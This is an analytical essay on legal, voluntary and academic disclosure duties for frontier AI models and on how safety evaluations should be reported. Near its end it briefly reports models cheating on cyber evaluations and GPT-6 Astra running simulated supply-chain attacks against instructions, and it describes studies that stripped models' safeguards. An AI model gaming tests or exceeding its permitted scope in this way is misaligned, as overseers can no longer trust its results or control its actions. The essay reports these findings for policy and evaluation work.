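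SB 53 requires little because its drafters wanted evidence first. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes an arrangement in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check the claims. So far the checking is limited. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), California has passed laws creating a voluntary scheme for accredited auditors and a registry for people who audit AI, but neither requires developers to undergo an audit. In September 2026 Newsom ordered agencies to draw up recommendations on mandatory verification and wider incident reporting. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that the state published its recommendations for new legislation on 18 November. These are proposals and do not change the current duties described above.

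### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have copied most of California's law. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a replacement text on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The replacement has two companion bills. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is the Assembly bill, A. 9449, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies the amended act as S. 8828, so that is the version to check for exact wording. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as the first law to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models.

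| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (A. 9449) | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Outside access that is not deployment | Mainly to develop or evaluate the model | Same | Mainly to research, develop or evaluate the model |
| Public transparency report | Before or at deployment | Same | Same, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
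| Confidential summaries on internal use | To the Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | To an office in the Department of Financial Services, which must agree to any other schedule | To the state's emergency management agency, which must agree to any other schedule |
| Critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
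| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

The extra word "researching" in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* could matter to academics, because giving a university group access to an unreleased model to study how it works would not trigger a transparency report. The exclusion is only for research on the model itself, so a lab that gave mathematicians access to work on an open problem would probably be deploying the model.

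Illinois's duty to publish a transparency report has no separate start date, so it appears to begin when the act takes effect in January 2027. A large developer's report must summarise assessments made under its safety framework, but Illinois does not require that framework until 2028. In practice, the same companies already need one for California.

In both states, a large developer also needs a current disclosure statement on file to develop a frontier model there, even if it hasn't deployed the model. The statement lists the company's names, offices, major owners and contact people, but not what its models can do. The Illinois audits should be more informative. From 2028, an independent auditor must assess the company's compliance each year, and the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

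### Federal plans in the United States

The US government has focused on getting its own access to models before release. Under an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, companies would voluntarily give the government access to advanced models for about a month before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The framework behind the scheme was still unpublished in August. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the government would hold models in high-security environments during the review, and the company's employees might have only limited access. If so, the review would restrict internal deployment as well as release. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026),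 advocates asked Trump to publish the framework. Until he does, outsiders can't tell what a lab has to show the government, and the public may learn nothing from the review.

A June 2026 draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would go further. It would require large developers to disclose, before releasing a model, which risks they had assessed, what they found and what they did about it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Auditors would check compliance every six months. The bill would also freeze, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI. Its disclosure duty, like California's, would begin with release.

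### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains two exclusions for research. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models, along with their output, if they are developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any system or model before it goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. A commercial lab will usually have to rely on Article 2(8), because it can't easily argue that a model it hopes to sell was developed solely for scientific research.

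The exemption in Article 2(8) ends when the lab first supplies the model in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge, so a free preview can count. Internal use is less clear. A recital (an explanatory passage at the front of the act) indicates that a company has not placed its general-purpose model on the market if it uses the model only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A lab whose internal model writes much of the code for its public products might not meet those conditions.

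The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under Article 52, the company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition or of learning that it will. The Commission's 2025 guidelines expect companies to estimate the computing power before a large training run, so a notice may be due months before anyone announces a result. The notice must explain why the model meets the condition. The Commission publishes a list of such models, but the company does not have to disclose safety information to the public at this point.

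The EU's AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents. Developers can demonstrate compliance by following the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. A company that signs the code must send the European Commission's AI Office a "Safety and Security Model Report" by the time the model is on the market. The report must describe the model and its expected uses, explain why the company considers the risks acceptable, and document its evaluations, its safeguards and any outside testing. A company acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 working days late if it supplies an interim one.

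The public gets less information than the AI Office because signatories publish a summary of the report only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive material. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaches since August 2026.

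### Marking generated images, sound and video

For media generators, Article 50 of the AI Act matters more than the rules on systemic risk, because it applies regardless of how much computing power was used in training. Providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable form so that software can detect it as artificial. The marks must be as effective and robust as is technically feasible. Exceptions include tools that only help with standard editing.

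People who use such a system professionally have a separate duty to disclose that any deepfake they publish is artificial. A deepfake is generated or altered media that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. If the work is evidently artistic or satirical, they can make the disclosure in a way that doesn't spoil it.

Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026. The EU amended the timetable that summer in a package of changes known as the Digital Omnibus. Under the political agreement of May 2026, generators already on the market before 2 August have until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks. Newer generators get no grace period. The extension applies only to the marks, not to the duty to disclose deepfakes.

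### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to publish a report with every significant new public release of a model more powerful than those then available. The report would cover the company's safety evaluations, the model's limitations, its effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. The companies also promised to develop watermarks or similar marks for audio and visual content from their publicly available systems. The commitments set no deadline in days, but they suggest that the report would come out at release.

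The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, apply earlier in a model's life but contain less about publication. The companies agreed to assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. They also agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. They promised to be publicly transparent about how they do this, except where that would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the benefit to society. They also promised to share more detail with trusted bodies such as their home governments. A company can keep these promises without publishing a report on any particular model.

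The latest public commitment is the White House accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with Trump on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures concern how a company supervises itself more than what it tells the public. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

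### What the companies require of themselves

Of the three leading labs, Anthropic has the clearest publication rule for internal models. Its policy requires it to publish a separate analysis within 30 days of finding certain serious new risks. Announcing a mathematical result does not trigger this requirement.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to evaluate significant agents even if only its own staff use them, provided they substantially advance the frontier of capability. The unit-distance model plausibly met that description. But the framework's commitment to publish test results and the reasoning behind a decision to deploy covers only "major deployments". In May 2026, the framework could therefore have required OpenAI to evaluate the model but not to publish the results. Axios reported in August 2026 that the company would rewrite its safety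 rules after the Hugging Face attack, so a newer version may apply to later announcements.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls for a safety case before external launch if a model reaches certain dangerous capability levels. It extended this to large-scale internal deployment of models that could greatly speed up AI research. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, the company "aims" to inform the appropriate government authorities. The framework does not commit Google to publishing the safety case when internal use begins.

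These policies are no longer entirely voluntary, because California can penalise a large developer under SB 53 for breaking its own published framework. This gives a company a reason to promise less, or to keep its legal framework separate from its more ambitious policy. Anthropic separated the two in December 2025, when it published a compliance framework for California alongside its *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

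### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025 Google introduced Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental, which it called its most intelligent AI model. Developers could try it in Google AI Studio, and paying subscribers could use it in the Gemini app. Within a week Google had opened it to free users of the app. In early April it began charging developers for a preview version with higher limits, although it had not published a model card.

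At the start of April, TechCrunch asked about the missing model card. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, replied that Google considered the release experimental, meaning that it put the model out in a limited way to get feedback and improve it before the full launch. She said Google had already done safety testing and adversarial red-teaming and would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. Fortune then reported that the missing card appeared to break promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits.

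Google published a six-page model card on 16 April, 22 days after the launch. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the documentation meagre and saw a race to the bottom on safety and transparency. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy objected that the card contained very little information and came weeks after the public got the model. Google published a fuller version later in April. It made the model generally available on 17 June, when it also published a technical report on the Gemini 2.5 models.

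In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. They accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments and argued that calling a publicly accessible model "experimental" did not release Google from its safety obligations. Google told TIME that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. It said its models, including Gemini 2.5, underwent rigorous safety checks, some of them by the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers.

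The charge about Seoul is weaker, because those commitments set no deadline for a report on each model. The 2023 White House commitments give the critics a better case. They cover significant new public releases, and anyone with a Google account could soon use this model. Google had also advertised it as the best available, so it could hardly call the release insignificant. These commitments also set no deadline, which gives Google a technical defence, but by 16 April people had been using the model for three weeks without the report that was supposed to accompany it. Google replied that it had tested the model, but the complaint was that it hadn't published the report.

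SB 53 was still a bill when Google launched the model. Had its definition applied, Google would presumably have argued that an experimental release served mainly to evaluate the model. That argument might work for a release to a few hundred recruited testers, but it would be hard to maintain for a free consumer app and a paid developer service, even if Google learned a lot from both.

### An unreleased video model

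Suppose a large Californian lab posts a paper on a new video generator in December 2026. The paper includes 40 sample clips and a table of benchmark scores. Only employees can use the model. The lab hopes to sell it in 2027, including in Europe, but has not set a date.

The lab's duties under California's SB 53 depend first on how much computing power it used to train the model. If training took less than 10^26 operations, the model is not a frontier model and the law requires nothing for it. If training took more, and the model is general enough to count as a foundation model, the lab still does not have to publish a transparency report, because no third party has access. It would have to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, and any statements about such risks in the paper would have to be accurate. New York's and Illinois'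 laws do not apply until January.

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model is put on the market. The Commission's guidelines treat a text-to-video model as general-purpose if its training used more than roughly 10^23 operations, but most of the duties for such models begin when the lab puts them on the market. Above 10^25 operations, the lab would have to notify the Commission within two weeks, whether or not it published a paper. The lab would not have to build machine-readable marks into the model's output until it released a product.

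If one of the clips shows a convincing fake of a real politician, the lab has published a deepfake, and an exclusion for research and testing may not cover a publicity page. A visible label on the clip would resolve this with almost no effort, and it would also help anyone who later finds the clip without the paper.

The public commitments add few requirements. The 2023 White House promises on reports and watermarks apply to public releases and publicly available systems. If the lab signed the Seoul commitments, it must have a framework and assess severe risks, but it doesn't have to publish the results with this paper. The lab's own policy probably covers weapons, hacking and loss of control, which are not the main dangers of a video generator.

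So the lab could publish the paper without breaking any of these rules, even if it didn't say how it keeps staff from making sexual images of real people, whether it filtered abuse material from the training data, or whether the clips carry a watermark. A conference might require more.

If a lab gives 20 film-makers access to a model so that they can make short films, they are third parties using it. If the model is above California's threshold, the transparency report is due by the day they get access. If the lab instead hires the same 20 people to look for ways around the model's filters, the access is mainly for evaluation and no report is due. The lab should write down which of these it is doing before it sends the invitations, because film-makers invited to test the filters may end up making films.

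## What conferences and journals ask of authors

If the lab with the unreleased video generator submits its paper to a machine-learning conference, it will have to answer questions about harm that the laws in the previous section don't cover. It may still not have to describe its safeguards. NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), one of the largest conferences in the field, asks about safeguards for models and data that authors release, and this lab is releasing neither.

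### From impact statement to checklist

NeurIPS first required all authors to write about harm in its 2020 *Call For Papers*, which made them include a statement on the "potential broader impact of their work", covering good and bad outcomes. The statement did not count towards the eight-page limit. The organisers added that they might reject a paper on ethical grounds, however good the science was.

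Authors had reason to be confused about whether an impact statement could get their paper rejected. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) point out in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* that NeurIPS promised in its FAQ not to reject a paper solely because of its impact statement. But reviewers could also flag a paper for a separate ethics review. Michael Littman, speaking for the conference in VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact and financial conflicts*, explained that a flagged paper would need a positive assessment from the ethics reviewers, and admitted that the norms were "not yet well established". About 9% of submissions had no impact section, though authors had to add one if their paper was accepted.

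The separate statement lasted one year. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) explained that authors wanted both more guidance and more flexibility. Authors could now discuss harms anywhere in the paper, and they answered a list of questions at the end with "yes", "no" or "n/a". The discussion had to fit within the page limit, which the program chairs raised from eight pages to nine. NeurIPS (2021) also published ethics guidelines, with questions about personal information and bias in data.

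In its 2022 checklist, NeurIPS told authors who identified negative impacts that they "should" also discuss ways to reduce them, such as limiting who can get a model or monitoring its misuse. By 2024 the checklist had added a separate question about safeguards for release. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) includes a copy of that version. The guidance on discussing ways to reduce harm has since weakened from "should" to "could" in 2026. Someone writing about an unreleased image generator therefore had a clearer instruction to mention safeguards in 2022 than in 2026.

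### The 2026 questions and an unreleased model

NeurIPS asks in question 11 of its 2026 template whether the paper describes "safeguards that have been put in place for responsible release". The question covers data and models with "a high risk for misuse", such as pre-trained language models, image generators and scraped datasets. Authors answer Yes, No or N/A and add a justification of one or two sentences, even for N/A. If they answer Yes, they should name the section that describes the safeguards.

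According to the guidance, N/A means the paper "poses no such risks". The question mentions only risks from releasing data or models, so authors who publish sample clips but withhold the model can argue that they have no release to safeguard. A strict reviewer might reply that others could use the published method to build a similar generator, but the wording favours the authors.

The general instructions let N/A mean either "not applicable" or "not available". A reader who sees only N/A can't tell whether the model is harmless, the lab is keeping it internal, or the authors lack the information, so the justification has to make that clear.

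For the video generator, the most relevant questions might work out like this:

| Question in the 2026 checklist | Meaning of N/A | Likely answer for the unreleased video generator |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Can others reproduce the main results? | The paper has no experiments | No, unless the lab offers some access or describes the model fully |
| 10. Does the paper discuss positive and negative impacts on society? | The work has no impact on society | Yes, with a discussion of deepfakes |
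| 11. Does it describe safeguards for releasing high-risk models or data? | The paper poses no such risks | N/A, because the lab is not releasing the model |
| 13. Does it document its new assets? | The paper releases no new assets | N/A |

Question 10 applies whether or not a model is released. The guidance gives the example that authors who improve generative models may point out that people could use them to make deepfakes for disinformation. NeurIPS also tells researchers, in the Code of Ethics in its 2026 handbook, to communicate whether others could use their approach for fraud, harassment or impersonating public figures. So the lab should acknowledge that its generator could produce fake videos of politicians, even if it doesn't describe what it is doing to prevent this.

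The lab will probably have more trouble with question 4. If a paper's contribution is a new model, NeurIPS expects authors to give other researchers either access to it or a way to reproduce it. Access can be limited, for instance to registered users, but there should be some way to verify the results, and according to the guidance, reviewers will view a No unfavorably. The lab might open a small preview to satisfy reviewers, but that would be at least a limited release, so the lab could no longer easily answer N/A to the question about safeguards.

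Authors reporting a theorem found by an unreleased language model could plausibly answer N/A on both impacts and safeguards. They would still have to describe how they used the model under question 16, since it was an important part of their method. Readers would learn that a model had found the proof, but not what restrictions the model was under.

A lab can disclose more in its justification for question 11. For example, it could write: "N/A. We are not releasing the model. About 30 employees use it behind a filter for sexual images of real people. We have not yet tested the filter." Readers would learn more about the model's current risks from this short answer than from a page on the future of film-making.

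### Other conferences and the journals

Most conferences on language technology use a checklist from ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing service of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). ACL Rolling Review introduced the checklist in *Arr Changes December* (2021) as a way to "inform and educate". NAACL's *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research* soon made a completed checklist a condition for appearing at the association's 2022 North American meeting.

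The ACL checklist is largely based on the 2021 NeurIPS one, but its question on risk suits an unreleased model better because it applies even when authors release nothing. ACL Rolling Review asks about every submission: "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?" Authors give the section if they answer Yes, or a reason if they answer No. The guidance also encourages, but does not require, authors to explain how they can protect their systems from misuse.

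The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) has required a separate impact statement since 2024. Authors choose its length. Those who think the usual consequences of machine-learning research need no discussion can comply by copying ICML's ready-made one-sentence statement that their work may have many consequences for society, none of which they feel they must highlight.

*Nature* and *Science* do not require a general impact statement. Their rules on misuse developed mainly around biology. *Nature* has life-science authors fill in a form that includes questions about dangerous biological research, and its editors can seek advice on whether a paper threatens security. *Science* has a similar process for biological research that others could misuse. Both journals normally expect authors to share the data and code behind their results, and *Nature* asks them to disclose any restrictions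 at submission. Under these policies, a model that designs toxins would probably get extra scrutiny, but a model that clones voices might not unless an editor or referee raised the issue. Referees sometimes do raise safety issues, and those at *Nature* got the Chinese company DeepSeek to add safety information to its paper on the R1 model.

### What reviewers can enforce

NeurIPS rejects a paper without review if its checklist is missing, but answering No or N/A is generally not a reason for rejection. ACL Rolling Review similarly rejects papers without review only if their authors systematically fail to give either a section or a justification. Both venues can therefore require authors to answer, but they have much less power over the quality of the answers.

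Reviewers at NeurIPS are supposed to take the checklist into account, but NeurIPS does not mention safeguards in any of the four criteria in its 2026 reviewer guidelines (quality, clarity, significance and originality). Reviewers can flag a possible breach of the Code of Ethics. Ethics reviewers then comment on the paper, but since 2021 they have not been able to reject it, so their role is weaker than the one Littman described in 2020. The program chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds in extreme cases. NeurIPS can also investigate a paper after publication, withdraw its published status and inform the authors' institutions.

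These penalties matter more for a lab that breaks the code than for one that discloses little. It is also hard for reviewers to notice what a lab has left out. They don't officially know who wrote the paper, and NeurIPS tells them not to look for a public version, so they can't be expected to compare the paper with the lab's system card or a news report about an incident. Outsiders can make that comparison after acceptance, when NeurIPS publishes the reviews and the final checklist, which makes the checklist at the end of a published paper worth reading.

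These requirements don't apply to preprints, which authors post online without waiting for peer review. NeurIPS allows authors to post a preprint under their own names, and nobody checks whether it includes a checklist. In 2020, NeurIPS papers were due on 5 June and final versions, with the compulsory impact statement, on 22 October. A lab that posted its preprint on the day it submitted could have had four and a half months of publicity before it had to publish a statement.

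Many labs don't submit their announcements to a conference. OpenAI and Anthropic announced their 2026 mathematical results themselves, so no conference checklist applied when the public first heard of them. NeurIPS warns that aggressive advertising of a paper under review may break its rules, but this is to protect anonymous reviewing, not for safety.

### How authors have answered

When NeurIPS required an impact statement, most authors wrote one. In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers accepted in 2020. They counted anything over 60 words as an attempt and read the 361 shorter ones by hand. About 10% of papers had effectively opted out, for example by writing "Not applicable". The opt-out rate was 25% for theory papers and 2% for papers on applications.

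Without a common requirement, authors in one relevant field rarely mentioned harm. For *The Ethical Implications of Generative Audio Models*, Barnett (2023) searched two databases for papers from February 2018 to February 2023 and read the 171 of 884 results that qualified, which covered music, speech and other sound. Only 16 (9%) discussed any possible negative impact, while 65% mentioned a positive one. Those 16 papers raised familiar harms, including fraud, deepfakes and copyright infringement.

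Barnett found no notable difference between peer-reviewed and unreviewed papers, but only 18 papers in her final set were known to be unreviewed. She read main texts and appendices but not linked websites, so a lab that described its safeguards only on a project page would have counted as not describing them. Her review also predates many of today's voice generators.

The contrast with NeurIPS suggests that a requirement gets authors to write something. The comparison is rough because Barnett read papers for mentions of harm, while Ashurst and colleagues mostly counted words, and the two samples cover different subjects. The NeurIPS sample also contained only accepted papers, whose authors had to include a section.

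The statements were usually short, with an average length of 169 words and a median of 138. In computer vision, the average was 166. Ashurst and colleagues also counted synonyms of "positive" and "negative" in each statement and found averages of 4.6 and 3.6. They rightly call this a crude measure, since an author can describe a serious harm without using any such word. The imbalance was proportionally larger for synonyms of "strength" and "limitation", which averaged 1.3 and 0.6.

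Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 randomly chosen statements and grouped what they found into themes. Some authors were specific; one group explained how its method could affect parole decisions. Others named a broad area of application without explaining what would change there, or wrote that the consequences depended on how people used the work. Many discussed technical problems, such as a method failing when its assumptions don't hold, but didn't always connect them to people who might be harmed.

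Lack of effort probably explains some of this. Nanayakkara and colleagues cite a small survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted to the conference. The majority spent less than two hours on their statement, and many saw it as a burden.

At NeurIPS in 2024, Goldberg and colleagues tested whether software could improve authors' checklist answers. They offered authors an assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4, that compared each answer with the paper and suggested changes. It received 234 submissions, including 40 papers that authors submitted twice. Of the 78 authors who answered a survey afterwards, over 70% found it useful and a similar share expected to revise their paper or answers. Among the 52 who described problems, 20 complained of inaccuracy and 14 thought it was too strict.

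These authors had volunteered, and most users didn't return the survey, so the results may be too favourable. A more basic weakness was that the assistant became significantly more lenient when the researchers had a language model rewrite the justifications to sound better, even if the justifications were made up. It could detect that a paper lacked a promised section on safeguards, but it couldn't check whether the safeguards existed.

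The newest of these figures are from 2024, so they don't show how authors answer the safeguards question in the 2026 template. More recent measurements mostly concern companies. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which developers scored only 40 out of 100 on average. The index covers what companies disclose about their models in general, so it can't be used to judge how authors fill in a conference form.

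### Whether the statements are boilerplate

Critics object that compulsory impact statements become boilerplate, because authors want their papers accepted, gain little from describing the dangers of their work, and soon learn which phrases are enough. Conferences have made this easier by supplying the wording. In 2020 NeurIPS offered a sentence for theoretical papers declaring that the authors foresaw no consequences for society, and ICML now offers a similar one for work on machine learning in general. A reader might then take a boilerplate statement as a sign that someone had looked for harms.

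Defenders of the requirement reply that authors who have to write about harms will at least look for them, and sometimes find one they can prevent. The best example in the 2020 data is OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, which had the longest statement, at 4,337 words. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of its authors had worked mainly on those questions. Ashurst and colleagues also report that 16% of researchers in a survey asked for outside help with their statement, and that some supporters of the requirement valued the thinking behind a statement more than its text.

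The typical statement was close to what the critics predicted, a paragraph written in under two hours with more about benefits than harms. A minority of statements support the defenders, but OpenAI might have written its long statement without the requirement, since it had staff working on the subject. None of these studies tested whether a statement led anyone to add a safeguard or delay a release, which the defenders would need to show. The 2020 requirement was also new and came with little guidance, so its results may understate what a better requirement could achieve.

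Asking authors to reflect on society may be the wrong approach for an unreleased model. The lab already knows who is using the model, which tests it has run and which filters are switched on. A few factual questions about these would be harder to answer with boilerplate, and a false answer would be easier to identify later.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that when authors claim an advanced model is safe enough, NeurIPS should require them to list each such claim, its scope, and the evidence needed to check it. If the evidence is too dangerous to publish, a confidential panel could examine it. If the authors can't share the evidence even with the panel, they could mention the claim but not base a conclusion about safety on it.

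The proposal would improve papers that discuss safety but do little about those that don't. It would cover any paper that reports a test of certain dangerous abilities, such as hacking without human help, whatever the result. It would not cover a paper that reports only ordinary benchmark scores and draws no conclusion about safety. A lab could avoid the extra work by leaving its safety tests out of the paper, so NeurIPS would also need to ask anyone submitting a capability paper whether such tests exist.

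## Reporting capabilities with the tested version and its safeguards

When a lab does publish a safety test, it usually gives the result as a percentage. The percentage means little unless readers also know what the lab tested and under what conditions. They need at least:

- the version of the model, down to the checkpoint (a copy saved at one point in training)
- which safeguards were on and which were off
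- the tools the model had, the software that let it use them, and the limits on time and computing power
- the number of attempts, and how the testers turned them into one score
- who ran the test
- how the tested version differs from any product the lab plans to sell

A capability report should give the version tested as well as the model's name, because versions with the same name can differ in capability. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview had completed AISI's simulated cyberattack, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had done so before, so anyone relying on the earlier checkpoint's results would have underestimated the newer one.

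Testers also limit how much computing a model can use. AISI found that raising this limit changes the measured capability, and even how fast AI appears to be improving, so a low score may only reflect a low limit. Cheating can also inflate a score. AISI found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, which is a reason to report whether anyone checked how the model succeeded.

Even the answer format can affect whether a test shows an improvement between models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's report on its o3 model. On a virology troubleshooting test, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% when asked to choose one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which designed the test, later asked both models to pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. Readers of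 OpenAI's report had therefore seen no improvement where there was one. SecureBio published its recommended format only after OpenAI's report, so this is not evidence that OpenAI chose the easier format to hide anything.

### Two models with the same published figure

In a hypothetical example, model A completes a harmful task in 2% of attempts without any safeguards. Model B does so in 40%, but its safeguards stop 95% of those successes, which leaves 2%. If each lab writes only that its model "completed the task in 2% of attempts", both statements are accurate, but readers will think the two models are equally dangerous, which is true only while B's safeguards work as well as they did in the test.

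| Share of B's successes that its safeguards stop | Success rate of A | Success rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2% | 2% |
| 90% | 2% | 4% |
| 50% | 2% | 20% |
| None | 2% | 40% |

Even a drop from 95% to 90% doubles B's success rate. Some people would never encounter the safeguards. An employee with an unfiltered internal version could get the full 40%, and a thief who copied the weights might get close to it. But publishing only the 40% would also mislead, because an ordinary customer of B gets no more harmful help than a customer of A.

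A 2% success rate is also less reassuring if people can keep trying. If ten attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. For B without safeguards, the same calculation gives more than 99%.

Real attempts may not be independent. Suppose the 2% is an average over 100 tasks, and the model always completes two of them and never completes the other 98. Someone who wants one of these tasks done, chosen at random, still has only a 2% chance after ten attempts. Tests often group attempts by task, and AISI has developed a statistical method that accounts for this grouping.

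Dependence between attempts can also raise the risk. People learn from failure, so a later attempt may have better odds than the first. If B's filter consistently misses one kind of request and a user discovers this, that user's later attempts will succeed 40% of the time. But the provider may notice the repeated attempts and close the account. A lab can't capture all of this in one figure, but it can report how many tasks it used, how many attempts it made at each, and how many tasks the model completed at least once.

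Media generators have the same problem. If a lab reports that 2% of 500 test clips broke its rule against sexual images of real people, readers need to know whether the lab generated one clip from each of 500 prompts or 50 clips from each of 10.

### FAR.AI's case for reporting both results

In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, argue that companies should publish both sets of results because either alone can mislead. Governments and companies can use pre-mitigation results to see what to prepare for if the safeguards fail, and post-mitigation results to see whether the safeguards work. A weak model can look safe even if its safeguards are poor, and the company may then put the same safeguards on a stronger successor.

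Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) illustrated this with four models in a later post, *Mind the Mitigation Gap*. They first asked each model multiple-choice questions about potentially dangerous chemistry, then turned the questions into realistic harmful requests and counted how often it complied. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the harmful requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 55% and 45% of the questions correctly, and each also complied with fewer than 15% of the requests.

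FAR.AI had no access to the models without their safeguards, so it used questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal. These questions are a reasonable substitute, but they test a model's knowledge of chemistry and not its ability to help with a whole project. The researchers also say their thresholds for sorting the models into safer and less safe were arbitrary.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, combine accuracy and compliance by multiplying them. This would give about 35–38% for GPT-4o and at most 11% for o1. The method assumes that a model is as likely to be right when it complies with a harmful request as when it answers a quiz question, which may not hold if it mostly refuses the requests it could answer best. When the researchers removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3 models, the gap between the safeguarded and unsafeguarded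 versions grew with model size. If that pattern holds generally, a post-mitigation figure reveals less about a model's underlying abilities as models get larger.

A model can score higher with its safeguards than without them. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that o1 did so on two chemical and biological tests, possibly because the training that removes refusals also damages other abilities. A lab therefore can't run only the pre-mitigation test and treat the result as an upper limit.

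FAR.AI also compared what developers had published. Its July 2025 account looked like this:

| Developer and model | Results before safeguards | Results after safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Yes, on a "low-refusal" version it did not clearly define | No |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | No | Yes, with little detail |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | Only a general statement that it had found no meaningful help to malicious users | None described |
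| Alibaba, Qwen-2.5 | No | Basic tests only |
| DeepSeek, R1 | No | No |

When FAR.AI posted its comparison table, it wrote that OpenAI had yet to publish a system card for o3, but OpenAI had already done so on 16 April. DeepSeek has since added safety information to its R1 paper. The table is therefore useful as evidence of how uneven reporting was, but not for ranking companies today.

OpenAI's documents for the launch of GPT-6 Astra cover both the model's dangerous capabilities and its safeguards. Its account of preparing the model for release discusses Astra's cyber capability along with trained refusals, classifiers and later checks for abuse, and describes how OpenAI tested them. Its launch-day safety overview adds that OpenAI ran new rounds of automated attacks on the safeguards. But when OpenAI first showed what Astra could do, in the ten mathematical results of 1 August, it gave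 no results on dangerous capabilities or safeguards.

Outside testers now supply some of the missing pre-mitigation results. FAR.AI wanted government institutes to have access to models without their safeguards, and by July 2026 AISI was testing models from more than one company with their cyber classifiers turned off.

### The September 2026 test of Astra

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and published the results on 28 September. Astra and two other models were supposed to carry out a security test within a limited area. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. All the attacks took place in a simulation, and AISI had switched off the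 classifiers OpenAI designed to block this behaviour.

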